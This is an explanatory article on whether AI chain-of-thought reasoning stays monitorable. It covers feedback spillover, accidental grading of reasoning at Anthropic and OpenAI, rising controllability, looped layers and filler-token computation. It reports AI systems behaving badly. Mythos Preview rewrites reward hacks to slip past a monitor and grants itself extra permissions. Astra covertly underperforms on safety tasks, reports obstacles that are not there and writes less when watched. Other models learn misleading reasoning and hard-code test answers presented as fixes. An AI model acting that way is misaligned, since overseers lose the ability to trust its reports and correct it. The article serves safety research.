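Repeated feedback from a monitor seems to make a model much better at evading it. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an assessment of its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of the monitor that searches training episodes for reward hacks. Anthropic took transcripts of hacks that the monitor reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to be less noticeable. A single rewrite lowered detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitor still flagged every hack often enough to rate it a severe issue. When Mythos Preview got up to ten rounds of five variants each, and saw the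 monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the repeated version unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train against this monitor. A developer who did would give the model similar feedback over far more attempts.

The obvious precaution is not to score the reasoning. Anthropic (2025) amended the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. Such a policy protects the reasoning only if rewarding the output does not also change the reasoning.

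### How a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

Researchers tested this assumption in a paper for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, and found that it failed in all three tasks. Training that penalised something in the output also removed it from the chain of thought. They call this feedback spillover and trace it to two causes in the policy-gradient update.

Write $z$ for the chain of thought and $y$ for the output. The task reward $T$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the penalty $P$ is negative when the output has the unwanted property. Both depend only on $y$. Since the model generates $z$ and then $y$, the update has one part for each:

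$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[(T+P)\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(T+P)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid q,z)\big].$$

The penalty appears in both parts, although nobody applied it to the reasoning. In the part for $z$, the penalty makes chains of thought less likely if they tend to lead to penalised outputs. The researchers call this conditional spillover.

Suppose a model earns one point for a correct answer, always answers correctly, and loses a point if its output mentions a certain file. Half of its chains of thought mention the file. The output mentions the file 60% of the time when the chain of thought does and 20% of the time when it doesn't, because a model tends to keep discussing what it has just written about. The average reward is 0.4 for reasoning that mentions the file and 0.8 for reasoning that doesn't. The overall average is 0.6, so mentioning the file in the reasoning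 has an advantage of −0.2, and training will make the model do it less often.

Parametric spillover comes from the other part of the update. Training adjusts the weights so that the output mentions the file less, but the same weights also produce the chain of thought. A network that learns to avoid a word in its output may therefore avoid it everywhere, including in its chain of thought.

Each cause has its own remedy. For parametric spillover, the researchers used two models, one to write the chain of thought and another to write the output, so that changes to the second model's weights can't affect the first. They call this "mind and face", and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, originally proposed it. For conditional spillover, they removed the penalty from the part of the update that trains the reasoning:

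$$\mathbb{E}\big[T\,\nabla\log\pi(z\mid q)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(T+P)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid q,z)\big].$$

With this change, called reward targeting, both kinds of reasoning in the example earn a reward of 1, so training no longer favours leaving the file out. But if reward targeting is used alone, training on the output can still change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. Mind and face alone still uses the penalty to train the reasoning model. The researchers therefore tested each method separately and then both together.

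### Three tasks

For each task, the researchers compared training with the task reward alone, with an added output penalty, and with the penalty plus one or both remedies. All results are averages over ten runs. They measured spillover by applying the output penalty's check to the chain of thought, and never used that measurement in training.

In one task, Qwen3-8B had to solve a reasoning puzzle and submit its answer by running a Python script. The researchers chose the correct answer at random and stored it in the script, so the model could succeed reliably only by reading the script. One version of the penalty was triggered by the word "verifier", the prompt's name for the script. Another used a language model to detect any mention of reading the script's code.

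In another experiment, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had to factor the derivative of a polynomial such as $(x-1)^2(x+2)^2$. One method is to expand the derivative to $4x^3+6x^2-6x-4$ and then look for factors. The product rule leads to $2(x-1)(x+2)(2x+1)$ without that expansion. Training penalized outputs that contained the fully expanded derivative.

In the remaining task, Qwen3-4B answered questions whose "correct" answers were chosen at random. A hint in the prompt revealed the answer, and a language model penalised outputs that mentioned the hint.

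| Task | Chain of thought after training with the penalty | With both remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with a script | mentions reading the script less often | spillover gone, training reward still high |
| Factoring a derivative | the expanded derivative disappears | most of it returns, same training reward |
| Questions with a hint | mentions the hint much less often | mentions about as frequent as without the penalty, training reward close to zero |

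The puzzle gives the clearest evidence. The model kept submitting the right answer, which it could get reliably only from the script, so a reader of its reasoning lost information about what it had done. The polynomial result is harder to interpret. The researchers say the model needs the penalized behaviour in all three tasks, but the product rule avoids the expanded derivative, and their prompts included worked examples of that rule. The untrained model ignored those examples, but if the penalty taught it to follow them, the expansion disappeared from its reasoning because the model had stopped using it, and the reasoning would still be accurate.

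On the hint questions, each remedy alone also kept the hint visible in the reasoning but lowered the training reward. Combining the remedies reduced the reward to nearly zero. The training reward is the sum of the task reward and the penalty, so a value near zero could mean either of two things, neither acceptable to a developer. The model may have stopped using the hint, or, if the penalty is as large as the task reward, it may have used the hint and kept mentioning it in the output.

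The researchers regard their results as strong evidence that training on outputs generally causes spillover. They didn't have to search for suitable tasks or penalties, and the chain of thought became less informative whenever the model learned both to solve the task and to avoid the penalty. This is persuasive for penalties on something the model would otherwise have written in both its chain of thought and its output. However, the largest model had 14 billion parameters, and the experiments can't show how strong the effect is in a frontier model that trains on thousands of different tasks. The researchers ask developers to measure the effect by training frontier models in environments built to cause spillover, and to explain in their safety cases how they have dealt with it.

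The results are compatible with the serial-depth argument, because the models could complete the tasks without writing the text that disappeared. They are also compatible with Guan and colleagues' finding that monitorability stayed mostly level during OpenAI's large training runs. Their monitorability scores average over many kinds of behaviour, so the average could stay level while one property that the training penalised disappeared from the reasoning.

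### Do the text and the result make compatible demands?

When experiments applied rewards to the reasoning itself, models sometimes learned to leave things out of it, but in other cases the text stayed informative. Other researchers proposed a framework in 2026 for predicting the outcome before training.

One analysis splits the reward into a part that depends only on the chain of thought and a part that depends only on the output. The first part determines which words the model writes, and the second determines what it has to compute. The analysis assumes that the text initially describes the necessary computation fairly well, and examines whether it can still do so when the model earns both rewards.

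- The rewards conflict if no text that scores well can describe the computation that the result requires. In one task, a model had to follow a series of coin flips and give the final state. A length penalty pushed it into abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty.
- The rewards are independent ("orthogonal" in the researchers' terms) if some text scores well and also describes the computation. A reward for writing in capital letters is an example, since a model can announce in capitals that it will cheat on the tests.
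- The rewards agree if writing a text that scores well forces the model to do computation that improves the result. A grader that rewards sound steps in a derivation would have this effect.

The same type of reward can belong in different categories. For example, a length penalty leaves room for an accurate text if it is mild and removes only repetition, but not if it is severe. To categorize a reward, a developer has to know roughly what the model must compute and how many words it takes to describe that computation.

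The researchers tested the framework on the coin flips and on a coding task in which a monitor looked for reasoning about a backdoor, a hidden weakness in a program. They used ordinary reinforcement learning and also in-context reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scored attempts in its prompt and its weights stay fixed. As predicted, monitorability collapsed under the conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. The evidence is weaker for the prediction that agreeing rewards improve monitorability, because the paper reports only that monitorability didn't drop. This was also not a hard test of the framework, since it used only two tasks, both chosen by the people who devised the categories.

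Conflicting rewards were also much harder for the models to optimise. The researchers think this explains why models in some earlier experiments didn't learn to obscure their reasoning, despite having an incentive to. If so, a short training run that leaves the reasoning intact is only weak evidence that a longer run with the same rewards would do the same.

An independent reward guarantees only that an accurate text exists. It does not favor that text over a misleading one with the same score, so the prediction depends on the model's initial tendency to write accurately. The prediction would be less reliable if earlier training had weakened that tendency, for instance by having the model imitate tidied-up reasoning.

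Spillover is a more serious problem for the framework. In the three spillover tasks, the chain of thought was not scored directly, so any text was acceptable. The framework would call this case independent and predict no harm, yet the reasoning became less informative because the output reward changed the model's words as well as its computation. Counting a penalty on the output as a weak penalty on the reasoning could repair the framework. The rewards in the puzzle task would then conflict, since the model had to read the script but was under pressure not to write about it.

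A developer can also remove the conflict by taking away the reward for misbehaving. During early internal use, Mythos Preview sometimes gave itself additional permissions or took destructive actions to get around an obstacle. Anthropic added training environments that penalise this behaviour and give no reward for completing the task, so the model gains nothing by doing it covertly. This seems sensible, although the same weights produce the reasoning, so training them to avoid the behaviour could also change the reasoning text, an effect called parametric spillover.

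### Reasoning that reached the grader by accident

A policy of keeping reasoning out of the reward can also fail because of a software error. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had let reward code see the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. The affected episodes involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering tasks. In some cases, the reward code included preference models, which score how good a response is. The error also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic gave no percentages for them.

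The company has since revised its estimates. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, quotes these figures from its report of August 2026:

| Model | Trained-on episodes with exposed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% |

The figure for Mythos Preview is lower than in April, perhaps because the new one counts only episodes that Anthropic used for training. But the list of affected models is longer, and thezvi describes the percentages as lower bounds. Anthropic admits that it found more leaks after believing it had removed almost all of them. According to the brokerage Webull, new controls are meant to reduce the share to less than 0.1%, which would be a 27-fold reduction from the share for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

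Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 that exposed the reasoning to graders in less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. In another earlier incident, graders saw the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic hadn't decided whether to avoid this.

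These percentages don't measure harm. Reward code that receives the chain of thought but ignores it does no harm, however many episodes it processes. A preference model that gives reasoning a lower score for mentioning a shortcut, while the task reward favours taking it, would create the harmful conflict described in the framework. The timing of the exposure also matters. Redwood Research thinks even the tiny leak in Opus 4.6 could have affected behaviour because it came so late in training.

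In April, Anthropic didn't know whether the error had significantly changed Mythos Preview's reasoning, but considered some effect plausible. Some evidence came from SHADE-Arena, which gives an agent a secret side task and measures how often the agent completes it unnoticed. In transcripts with long chains of thought, the success rate was about 3.8% for Mythos Preview, up from about 0% for previous models. On Anthropic's own similar test, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus, depending on the setting. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than its predecessors, so neither result isolates the effect of the error.

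By August, Anthropic had apparently become more pessimistic. In thezvi's paraphrase, it now believes that the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, as reflected in SHADE-Arena, but sees no evidence that the model's reasoning became less faithful. Both judgements can be right, because a model can learn to omit a topic and still accurately describe the steps it writes down.

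The large leaks should have been easy to find. Redwood Research suggests that someone could have inspected the exact input to the reward code in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes are affected, the probability that the sample contains at least one of them is $1 - 0.92^{100}$, or more than 99.9%. If 0.01% are affected, the probability is about 1%, so smaller leaks need an automated check. One option is to change only the chain of thought in a recorded episode and see whether the reward changes. Working from outside the company, Redwood Research estimates that it would have taken a few hours to notice the error in the earlier models and a couple of person-weeks to build a process that catches most such errors before training.

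Leaked reasoning can also affect later models. Anthropic trained Mythos Preview early on with transcripts from previous models, which had learned from transcripts of still earlier ones. This chain goes back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Fixing the reward code doesn't remove habits that a new model learns from earlier models' transcripts.

### OpenAI's tests for damage

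OpenAI also accidentally gave some graders the reasoning of several recent models during training. It discovered this by building a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought and running it on past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, written after OpenAI shared a draft of its findings, reports that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

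OpenAI then looked for damage in three ways. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that couldn't, to see whether the reasoning affected scores. The two kinds agreed about as often as two blind graders with slightly different prompts did. It also tracked the monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this score, but didn't repeat it for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Finally, it ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on chains of thought, and the amounts it tried didn't change the properties it measured. All but one of these experiments exposed more samples than the accidents had in any released model. OpenAI concluded that the accidental training was unlikely to have had substantial effects.

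Redwood Research mostly agrees. Its reviewer says the investigation removed 80% of the concern the accident had caused him about deploying these models. He is still concerned about effects that the tests could have missed because they were too small or too specific.

Comparing graders can detect only fairly large effects. If two blind graders with different prompts disagree 3% of the time, nobody would notice if seeing the reasoning changed 1% of the scores. Even an effect that small could add up to a lot of pressure over a large training run. Redwood Research guesses that the run for GPT-5.4 Thinking involved ten trillion tokens. If so, 1% of the affected 1.5% is 1.5 billion tokens.

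The review proposes a better measurement, $\varepsilon$, which is the difference that the reasoning makes to the reward divided by the reward's usual variation. In the simplest model of reinforcement learning with small updates, training on $N$ attempts should change the chain of thought about as much as training on $\varepsilon N$ attempts with a reward that depends only on the chain of thought. If $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, ten million attempts would be equivalent to 1,000 attempts of direct training on the reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published the ratio or the scale of its training, which it treats as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't calculate this for the real models.

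Some damage might also leave the monitorability score unchanged. Redwood Research imagines a model that mentions an unwanted goal, such as gaining power, in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and a grader that lowers the reward only in those. They would make up 0.0015% of all attempts (the review says 0.015%, a multiplication error). Over a long training run, the model might learn not to mention the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same. A test of whether a monitor can detect the use of a hint or a particular route to a solution wouldn't show the change. OpenAI's deliberate experiments don't rule it out either, because they tested other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, and some properties may respond to training pressure faster than others.

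The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accidents suppressed something of this kind. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they considered this unlikely but couldn't share their reasons. If it did happen, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful plan while the model was carrying it out. The main loss would be early evidence that the model had such goals, and future models trained on its outputs could also learn not to mention them.

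How convincing the evidence is therefore depends largely on how far readers trust OpenAI. OpenAI added answers to the reviewer's most important questions before publishing its findings, and with that information the conclusion looks reasonable. Redwood Research itself judges that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI had reported selectively.

Redwood Research also warns against focusing too much on these accidents, because imitation of earlier models and spillover from output rewards could easily have had a larger effect than so little direct grading. Its researcher Ryan Greenblatt makes a similar guess about Anthropic in Redwood's earlier post. He thinks Claude models write down considerably less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, and that training has in effect worked against the chain of thought, mostly by routes other than the leaks. He also thinks Claude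 doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its output and sometimes thinks in the output, so pressure on one is likely to affect the other.

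## Why do some newer models write down less of what they compute?

A model's chain of thought can leave things out even if no grader scores it. If the model can do some of the work in its activations, it doesn't need to write that work down, and if it can steer what it writes, it can keep a subject out of the text. Researchers track the first ability with no-CoT capability, which is how well a model solves problems when it must answer without a chain of thought. They track the second with controllability, which is how often a model can change the form of its chain of thought when told to. Both measures rose sharply in OpenAI's models during 2026.

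A model's ability to do a task without writing and its control over what it writes are both only proxies for monitorability. An agent that can hard-code an expected answer in a single pass may still write down its plan first, and one that has to write in order to fix the code may never mention copying the answer from the test file. Controllability is an even looser guide. An agent told to use only lowercase might write "i will copy the expected answer from the test file", which follows the instruction and still reveals the plan to a monitor. The spillover experiments suggest that a model can also omit a subject without being able to do so on request.

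Deliberate evasion is hard to test directly. According to *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, current models seem to lack reasons to evade a monitor. If researchers supply a reason, a model may still fail to evade because it is unreliable or because it reports honestly, so a failure doesn't show that it was unable to hide anything. Testing whether a model can follow instructions about its chain-of-thought text avoids part of this problem, because models normally try to follow instructions.

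### Told to leave a word out

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced a test suite, CoT-Control. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. A model might have to reason through a genetics question without using the word "chromosome", reason only in lowercase, or add a given word to every sentence of its reasoning. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

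Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists the suite's first 13 subjects, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek R1 and both gpt-oss models. Scores for current frontier models ran from 0.1% to 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports a higher score of 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which OpenAI presumably no longer counted as current. When the instruction applied to their final output rather than their reasoning, the models complied far more often, between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time. When told to avoid "XOR", GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it had already used the word, then used it four more times.

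Larger open-weight models had somewhat more control than smaller ones, and all had less when they reasoned for longer. Reinforcement learning also reduced control. The controllability score of OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, a small open model, fell by more than a factor of ten as it was trained on mathematics problems. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised scores by up to four percentage points. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but it called the score an early warning sign and began publishing it for new models.

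### From under 2% to 61%

The warning came within six months. Financial Express reports the scores from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which compares chains of thought of similar length:

| Model | Compliance, chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens | Tokens per slip, if slips are independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 245 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 550 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 2,000 |

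The last column assumes that a model breaks the instruction with the same probability $s$ at each token, so it gets through $n$ tokens without a slip with probability $(1-s)^n$. Astra's compliance rate of 60.9% at 1,000 tokens implies about one slip per 2,000 tokens. An eightfold drop in the slip rate is enough to raise compliance 36-fold, from GPT-5.5 Thinking's rate to Astra's. By the same formula, Astra would get through a 10,000-token chain without a slip only 0.7% of the time. Real slips aren't independent, and some instructions are harder than others, but the formula shows why scores at different lengths aren't comparable. For instance, The Decoder's figure of 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking is for chains of 10,000 characters.

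Comparing chains of the same length may even understate the change. Astra uses fewer tokens than Sol, so a 1,000-token chain from Astra probably comes from a harder problem than one from Sol, and the March study found less control on harder tasks.

Claude models had generally scored higher than OpenAI's before GPT-6 Astra closed the gap. Some observers suspect that Anthropic's accidental scoring of reasoning contributed to Claude's high scores, which is plausible but unproven. In the system card that thezvi quotes, OpenAI describes its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

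### What Astra does not need to write

Astra is also unusually capable without a chain of thought. The newsletter Understanding AI quotes an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without one were 8.6 times those of the next best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if Fable 5.1 solved half the tasks, Astra would solve about 90%, and if Fable 5.1 solved a tenth, Astra would solve about 49%. AISI also found a large jump. It estimated that Astra, without a chain of thought, could solve mathematics problems that take people about half an hour, but warned that some test problems may have been in Astra's training data.

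OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra can leave out reasoning it doesn't need but can't disguise the reasoning a task requires. When Astra was notified that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less, especially when it was doing something harmful. Monitors given only the reasoning missed some of these cases, but monitors also given the actions remained reliable. In another test, Astra had to solve unrelated mathematics problems without the monitor noticing. It solved them, but a monitor checking for irrelevant mathematics caught it every time.

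That monitor had a known target, mathematics, which is easy to recognize. But an agent that meant to hard-code the answers in `parse_price` could write a list of the test inputs, and an agent making an honest repair could reasonably write the same list.

thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* reports that in ordinary work at OpenAI, Astra abandoned working solutions on safety and alignment tasks and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors flagged nothing. OpenAI then built matched coding tasks and presented them as either safety or capabilities research. Astra met about 10% of the hidden grading criteria under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Adding an instruction to be careful widened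 the gap by half.

Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher, sees no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggests that Astra treats the tasks as dubious without openly refusing them. Whether or not it was strategic, underperforming takes no chain of dependent steps, so the serial-depth argument gives no reason to expect Astra to write down a decision to underperform.

The omissions also make it harder to tell whether Astra behaves better than Sol. According to Financial Express, Astra drew roughly half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the flags depend partly on reading the reasoning, a model that writes less will draw fewer flags even if it behaves the same.

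### Four influences on the two proxies

Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, gave OpenAI's explanation in September. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote that its ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was progressively diminishing. He named three causes:

- Models now mix reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which blurs the line between scored output and unscored reasoning.
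- Models are becoming better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Better pretraining makes models much more capable without any written reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (10 November 2026) examined such causes through the two proxies. Better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI concludes that its models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

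The study measures pretraining by perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_{<t})\Big).$$

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity can require unwritten reasoning, as in the *Polymer* citation that Lindsey and colleagues traced. The year comes directly after the volume number, so a network that predicts it well has to do the addition in its activations. Human text is full of results without working, and training on them rewards a network for computing without writing down the steps.

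Training on model-generated data could raise controllability through imitation. If an earlier model's transcripts contain tidy reasoning in a prescribed form, a new model trained on them will produce that form more easily. This mechanism is plausible but not established.

The March finding that reinforcement learning reduced controllability is compatible with the November finding that it can increase it, because reinforcement learning can reward very different things. OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math trained only on mathematics problems, which doesn't reward a model for writing its reasoning in a prescribed way. If the most useful reasoning is long and repetitive, this training will make it more common, regardless of formatting instructions in the prompt, such as to use lowercase letters. Training also rewards a frontier model for following instructions, writing to people and formatting tool calls.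 Better control of the output can carry over to the reasoning, as the effect of an output penalty did in the spillover experiments.

How much a model relies on its written reasoning probably matters too. Tomek Korbak, who worked on both studies at OpenAI, reported in September that controllability had risen during Astra's reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. He also found that controllability correlated strongly with no-CoT capability across several generations. A model that has to work through the chromosomes in writing will have trouble avoiding the word, but one that can solve the genetics question without writing out its reasoning can fill its chain of thought with whatever the instruction allows. Training would then reduce controllability in a small model that learns to depend on long reasoning and increase it in a large one that depends on it less and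 less.

If this is right, the two proxies partly measure the same thing, so a rise in both is weaker evidence than it looks. Training one copy of a model only on mathematics and another only on instruction-following would help separate the explanations. But Xiong and colleagues found that instruction-following data made their small models mention hints more reliably, so the same kind of training might improve both control of the reasoning and monitorability.

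Inc. Russia reports that in some of the November study's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors, which is another reason for caution. It also notes that a smaller model with long reasoning can sometimes match a larger one with short reasoning. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power for the same result, so a company that serves millions of requests has a financial reason to prefer the larger one, which writes less.

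### Layers that run more than once

One architectural change caused a public dispute. Astra uses a technique called recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer, which lets a network do more work before it writes each token. An ordinary network uses each layer once per token. With recurrent depth, the process goes like this:

1. The latest token becomes a vector, and the lower layers process it as usual.
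2. At the end of a chosen block of layers, the network sends the activations back to the start of that block.
3. The same layers, with the same weights, process them again. The activations now contain results from the first round, so the second round can build on those results.
4. After the last round, the activations continue to the top of the network, which produces a token.

If a network has $L$ layers and runs a block of $k$ of them $r$ times, the activations pass through

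$$L + (r-1)\,k$$

layers per token. In gpt-oss-120b, which has no loop, running the middle 18 of the 36 layers twice would make the path 54 layers long, and running the whole stack ten times would make it 360. The additional rounds take time but no additional weights. Understanding AI gives the example of a 100-layer model, looped twice, that might reason nearly as well as a 200-layer model while needing less memory.

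A calculation that is too long for one ordinary pass may fit into a looped one, so the model no longer has to write down its intermediate results. This makes monitoring harder, because people can read what passes from one round to the next only by examining activations.

### What the factor of two settles

The Information, a technology news site, reported Astra's use of the technique at the start of September. Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that such methods might make monitoring difficult or impossible. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research was most worried that a developer would next extend the loop until the model does nearly all its reasoning in activations. Critics also pointed out that Korbak and colleagues, including OpenAI researchers, had asked developers a year earlier to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

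Pachocki replied within hours that OpenAI's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, the comparison Sheffield and colleagues quote. He wrote that he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race towards models nobody can monitor. Several critics were relieved. If a pass is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, Astra still needs written tokens for long calculations, because running a network twice provides only as many layers in a row as two ordinary tokens would.

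Outsiders can't check this claim because OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's depth. The comparison is also with a model from 2023, not Astra's immediate predecessor. If Sol had half of GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. Even a doubling can matter for some tasks. For example, a task that needs 50 layers in a row can fit in a single pass of a 72-layer network but not a 36-layer one.

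Few people in the dispute deny that monitorability is falling. Pachocki attributes the fall mainly to causes other than architecture, and in September Korbak agreed, naming a jump in intelligence as the likely cause. The November finding that some architectural changes improve no-CoT reasoning is consistent with their view if Astra's loop is short. OpenAI could settle much of the question by publishing monitorability scores for two versions of a model that differ only in the number of rounds.

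The deeper disagreement is over whether to continue. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. In a joint letter quoted by Understanding AI, they argued that companies relying on monitorability for safety should not proceed with developments that reduce it further. The three had been pressing for industry-wide commitments, and Korbak and Balesni linked their dismissals to that work. OpenAI said the researchers had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. Pachocki also supports slowing down until the industry has shared safety standards, but he argues that developers need stronger models to defend against dangerous ones.

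### Computing over meaningless tokens

A model can also do more unwritten computation without changing its architecture. If the text between the question and answer is filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, the network still computes activations at each position, and later tokens can draw on them. The filler is the same for every question, so it can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. It lets the network do more computation in parallel but, unlike recurrent depth, doesn't lengthen the sequence of layers.

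In 2024, Pfau and colleagues found that filler improved performance on tasks that a network can split into parallel parts, but only after training with filler. This fits Lanham and colleagues' earlier test, in which rows of dots gave an untrained model no benefit. Newer models can use filler without such training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models that had to answer immediately. The table shows a selection of their results, as percentages of correct answers, with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler:

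| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 | 57.0 | 71.8 | 81.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 | 61.7 | 96.0 | 97.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 | 40.2 | 61.0 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 | 32.7 | 70.6 | 77.9 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 | 13.4 | 42.2 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 | 9.7 | 69.6 | 69.2 |

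Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, 30 points on arithmetic, but this result is unreliable. Its interface didn't let the researchers insert the filler themselves, so the result may depend on which responses they could count. If the reported margins of error are standard errors, as the other models' figures suggest, the margin for Opus 4.6 matches a sample of about 80 problems, not the full 1,000.

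The most helpful kind of filler differed between models. Counting didn't help Qwen3-235B with multiplication, but some other kinds of filler did. Probes predicted the correct answer better from this model's activations on helpful filler than on unhelpful filler, so activation monitors might detect computation that text monitors can't. But extra computation doesn't explain every gain. In one multiplication test, accuracy improved even when Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from using information from the question, so those positions can't have been computing the answer.

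They also gave two models a hidden rule to answer "N/A" whenever the product met a certain condition. With filler, Claude Opus 4.5 applied the simplest rule, that the product is odd, in 44.5% of the cases where "N/A" was correct, up from 33.5%, and multiplied just as well as before. This rule requires very little hidden work, because a product is odd exactly when both factors end in an odd digit. Opus 4.5 improved little on harder rules. Qwen3-235B went from 0% to 98.8% on the simplest rule, but its multiplication became much worse. The percentages exclude cases where "N/A" was wrong, so a model that answered "N/A" too often would also score well.

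Training mostly failed to strengthen the effect. Neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning gave Qwen3-235B a benefit from filler that persisted at test time. Baherwani and colleagues then tried rewards that might push the model to hide useful work inside ordinary reasoning. In one experiment, the model had to answer two questions, and a monitor penalised it for working on the second in its reasoning for the first. It wrote empty text and still answered 96.5% of the second questions correctly. Replacing that text with a single random token didn't lower its accuracy, so the text contained no hidden work.

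Another reward did teach the model to write misleading reasoning. It gave credit for a correct answer but subtracted credit if an untrained copy of the model could get the same answer from the reasoning. The model learned to state the right answer early, write a word such as "wait", and then argue for a wrong one. A reader would think it had changed its mind, but it still gave the right answer at the end.

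## Can training bring the text closer to the computation?

Baherwani and colleagues rewarded a model for reasoning that didn't give the answer away, and it learned to mislead its readers. Rewarding reasoning that leads other models to the answer should therefore make the text less misleading. Several groups have tried similar rewards, while others have changed how the network learns from an ordinary outcome reward or trained it to admit to particular shortcuts. Nearly all of these methods optimise a proxy that is easier to measure than faithfulness, so a model may learn to raise its score without its text becoming a better report of its computation.

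### Weakening the direct path from prompt to answer

Jia and colleagues kept the usual outcome reward and changed only the step that adjusts the weights. During that step, one of four changes weakens the shortcut path:

- The update mask sets the attention score from every answer token to every prompt token to $-\infty$, so the answer can't draw on the prompt directly.
- The gradient mask leaves these connections in place but stops the training signal from strengthening them.
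- The CoT gradient lets only the chain-of-thought tokens contribute directly to the change in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the network's internal representation of the prompt in a damaging direction, so reading the answer straight off the prompt becomes less reliable.

After training, the model runs normally, with none of these changes in place.

Jia and colleagues trained a small Gemma 3 model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to follow the guess, mostly without mentioning it, and its accuracy levelled off at about 75%. With each of the four changes, the guessed number appeared in the chain of thought much more often. This measure is lenient, because it also counts cases where the model copies the guess and writes it at the end of a sham calculation. In a stricter test, they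 altered the number either in the prompt or in the chain of thought and compared the effects on the answer. During ordinary training, the number in the prompt increasingly dominated the answer. With either mask or the CoT gradient, the number in the chain of thought affected the answer about as much as the number in the prompt, or more.

On the code-repair task, the models kept hard-coding the expected answers. Three of the changes made the lookup table appear in the reasoning far more often, while the gradient mask didn't help. In an example from Jia and colleagues, the reasoning lists problems with empty input and invalid formats, then introduces a draft of the table as a corrected version, so the text still presents the hack as a bug fix. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would catch the table, but one that also reads the code gains little because the table is there too.

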